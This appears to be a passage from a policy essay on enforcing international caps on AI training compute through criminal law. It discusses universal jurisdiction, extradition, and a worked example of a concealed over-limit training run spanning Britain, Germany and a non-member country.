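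Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, who worked on chemical and biological weapons control, drafted a more practical model in the 1990s. Their treaty would have required members to prosecute or extradite anyone on their territory who had worked on such weapons, whatever their nationality. Governments never adopted it. A similar rule for AI would leave offenders fewer places to hide and would not need a new court. It might also persuade engineers that a grave breach is wrong in itself, which the manager surveys suggest could matter more than the punishment.

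The main argument against universal jurisdiction over AI violations is that torture is always wrong everywhere, whereas a run that breaks a compute limit could be legal a year later. Prosecutions could also be politically motivated. Belgium once let its courts try grave international crimes committed anywhere in the world, but it repealed the law in 2003 after complaints against foreign leaders, including Americans, and strong pressure from Washington. Countries might also arrest a rival's engineers to learn its secrets.

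These objections are strongest against a crime that covers every breach. A treaty could restrict the duty to extradite or prosecute to people who knowingly took part in a concealed run of at least, say, ten times the limit in force at the time. Smaller breaches could remain ordinary national offences.

### One breach in three countries

Suppose Britain and Germany have joined a treaty that caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP and requires members to extradite or prosecute, and both have passed the draft compute offence described earlier. A London developer rents 10,000 chips in a third country, which has not joined, and secretly uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model. The table shows what could happen to four people who knew the total compute.

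| Person | What they did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, a British citizen in London | Ordered the run | Trial in Britain |
| Run leader, a German citizen in Munich | Started it remotely | Germany refuses to extradite its citizen to Britain, but must submit the case to its own prosecutors |
| Founder, now living in the third country and no longer British | Planned the run and sent instructions to London | Britain can file charges, but can't arrest the founder unless they travel |
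| Data-centre manager, a citizen of the third country who lives there | Hid the run from the developer's auditors | No crime at home, so no extradition |

British and German law would have to make it an offence to start or order a run even if the chips are abroad. Otherwise, the run leader could argue that everything illegal happened in the third country. The breach is too small for the "ten times the limit" rule, so if the manager visited other members, they would have no duty to prosecute. A larger breach would raise a harder question of fairness, because the manager's country never agreed to the limit and the manager never had a vote on it. Still, the manager helped a British company deceive its auditors, and Britain could reasonably make that a crime.

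The third country has no duty to hand over the data centre's logs. Investigators could start with the developer's bank records. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the largest legal run would cost

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 × 10,000 × $2 ≈ $13.9 million.

The actual run cost about $16.7 million. The extra $2.8 million would justify questions, but the developer could say that the chips had run inefficiently. The run leader could settle the matter by disclosing the model's size and the amount of data.

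That witness would need protection in both countries. If German prosecutors promised leniency but British prosecutors could still use the confession to bring their own charges, the run leader would do better to keep quiet. The treaty should therefore let one country negotiate leniency on behalf of all members.

The trained parameters would still be in the third country, where neither Britain nor Germany could seize them. Convicting the chief executive and the run leader would not stop the founder from using the model or training a larger one. To prevent that, treaty members would have to keep large numbers of advanced chips out of countries that refused to join, or sell them only to buyers who let inspectors check how the chips were used.
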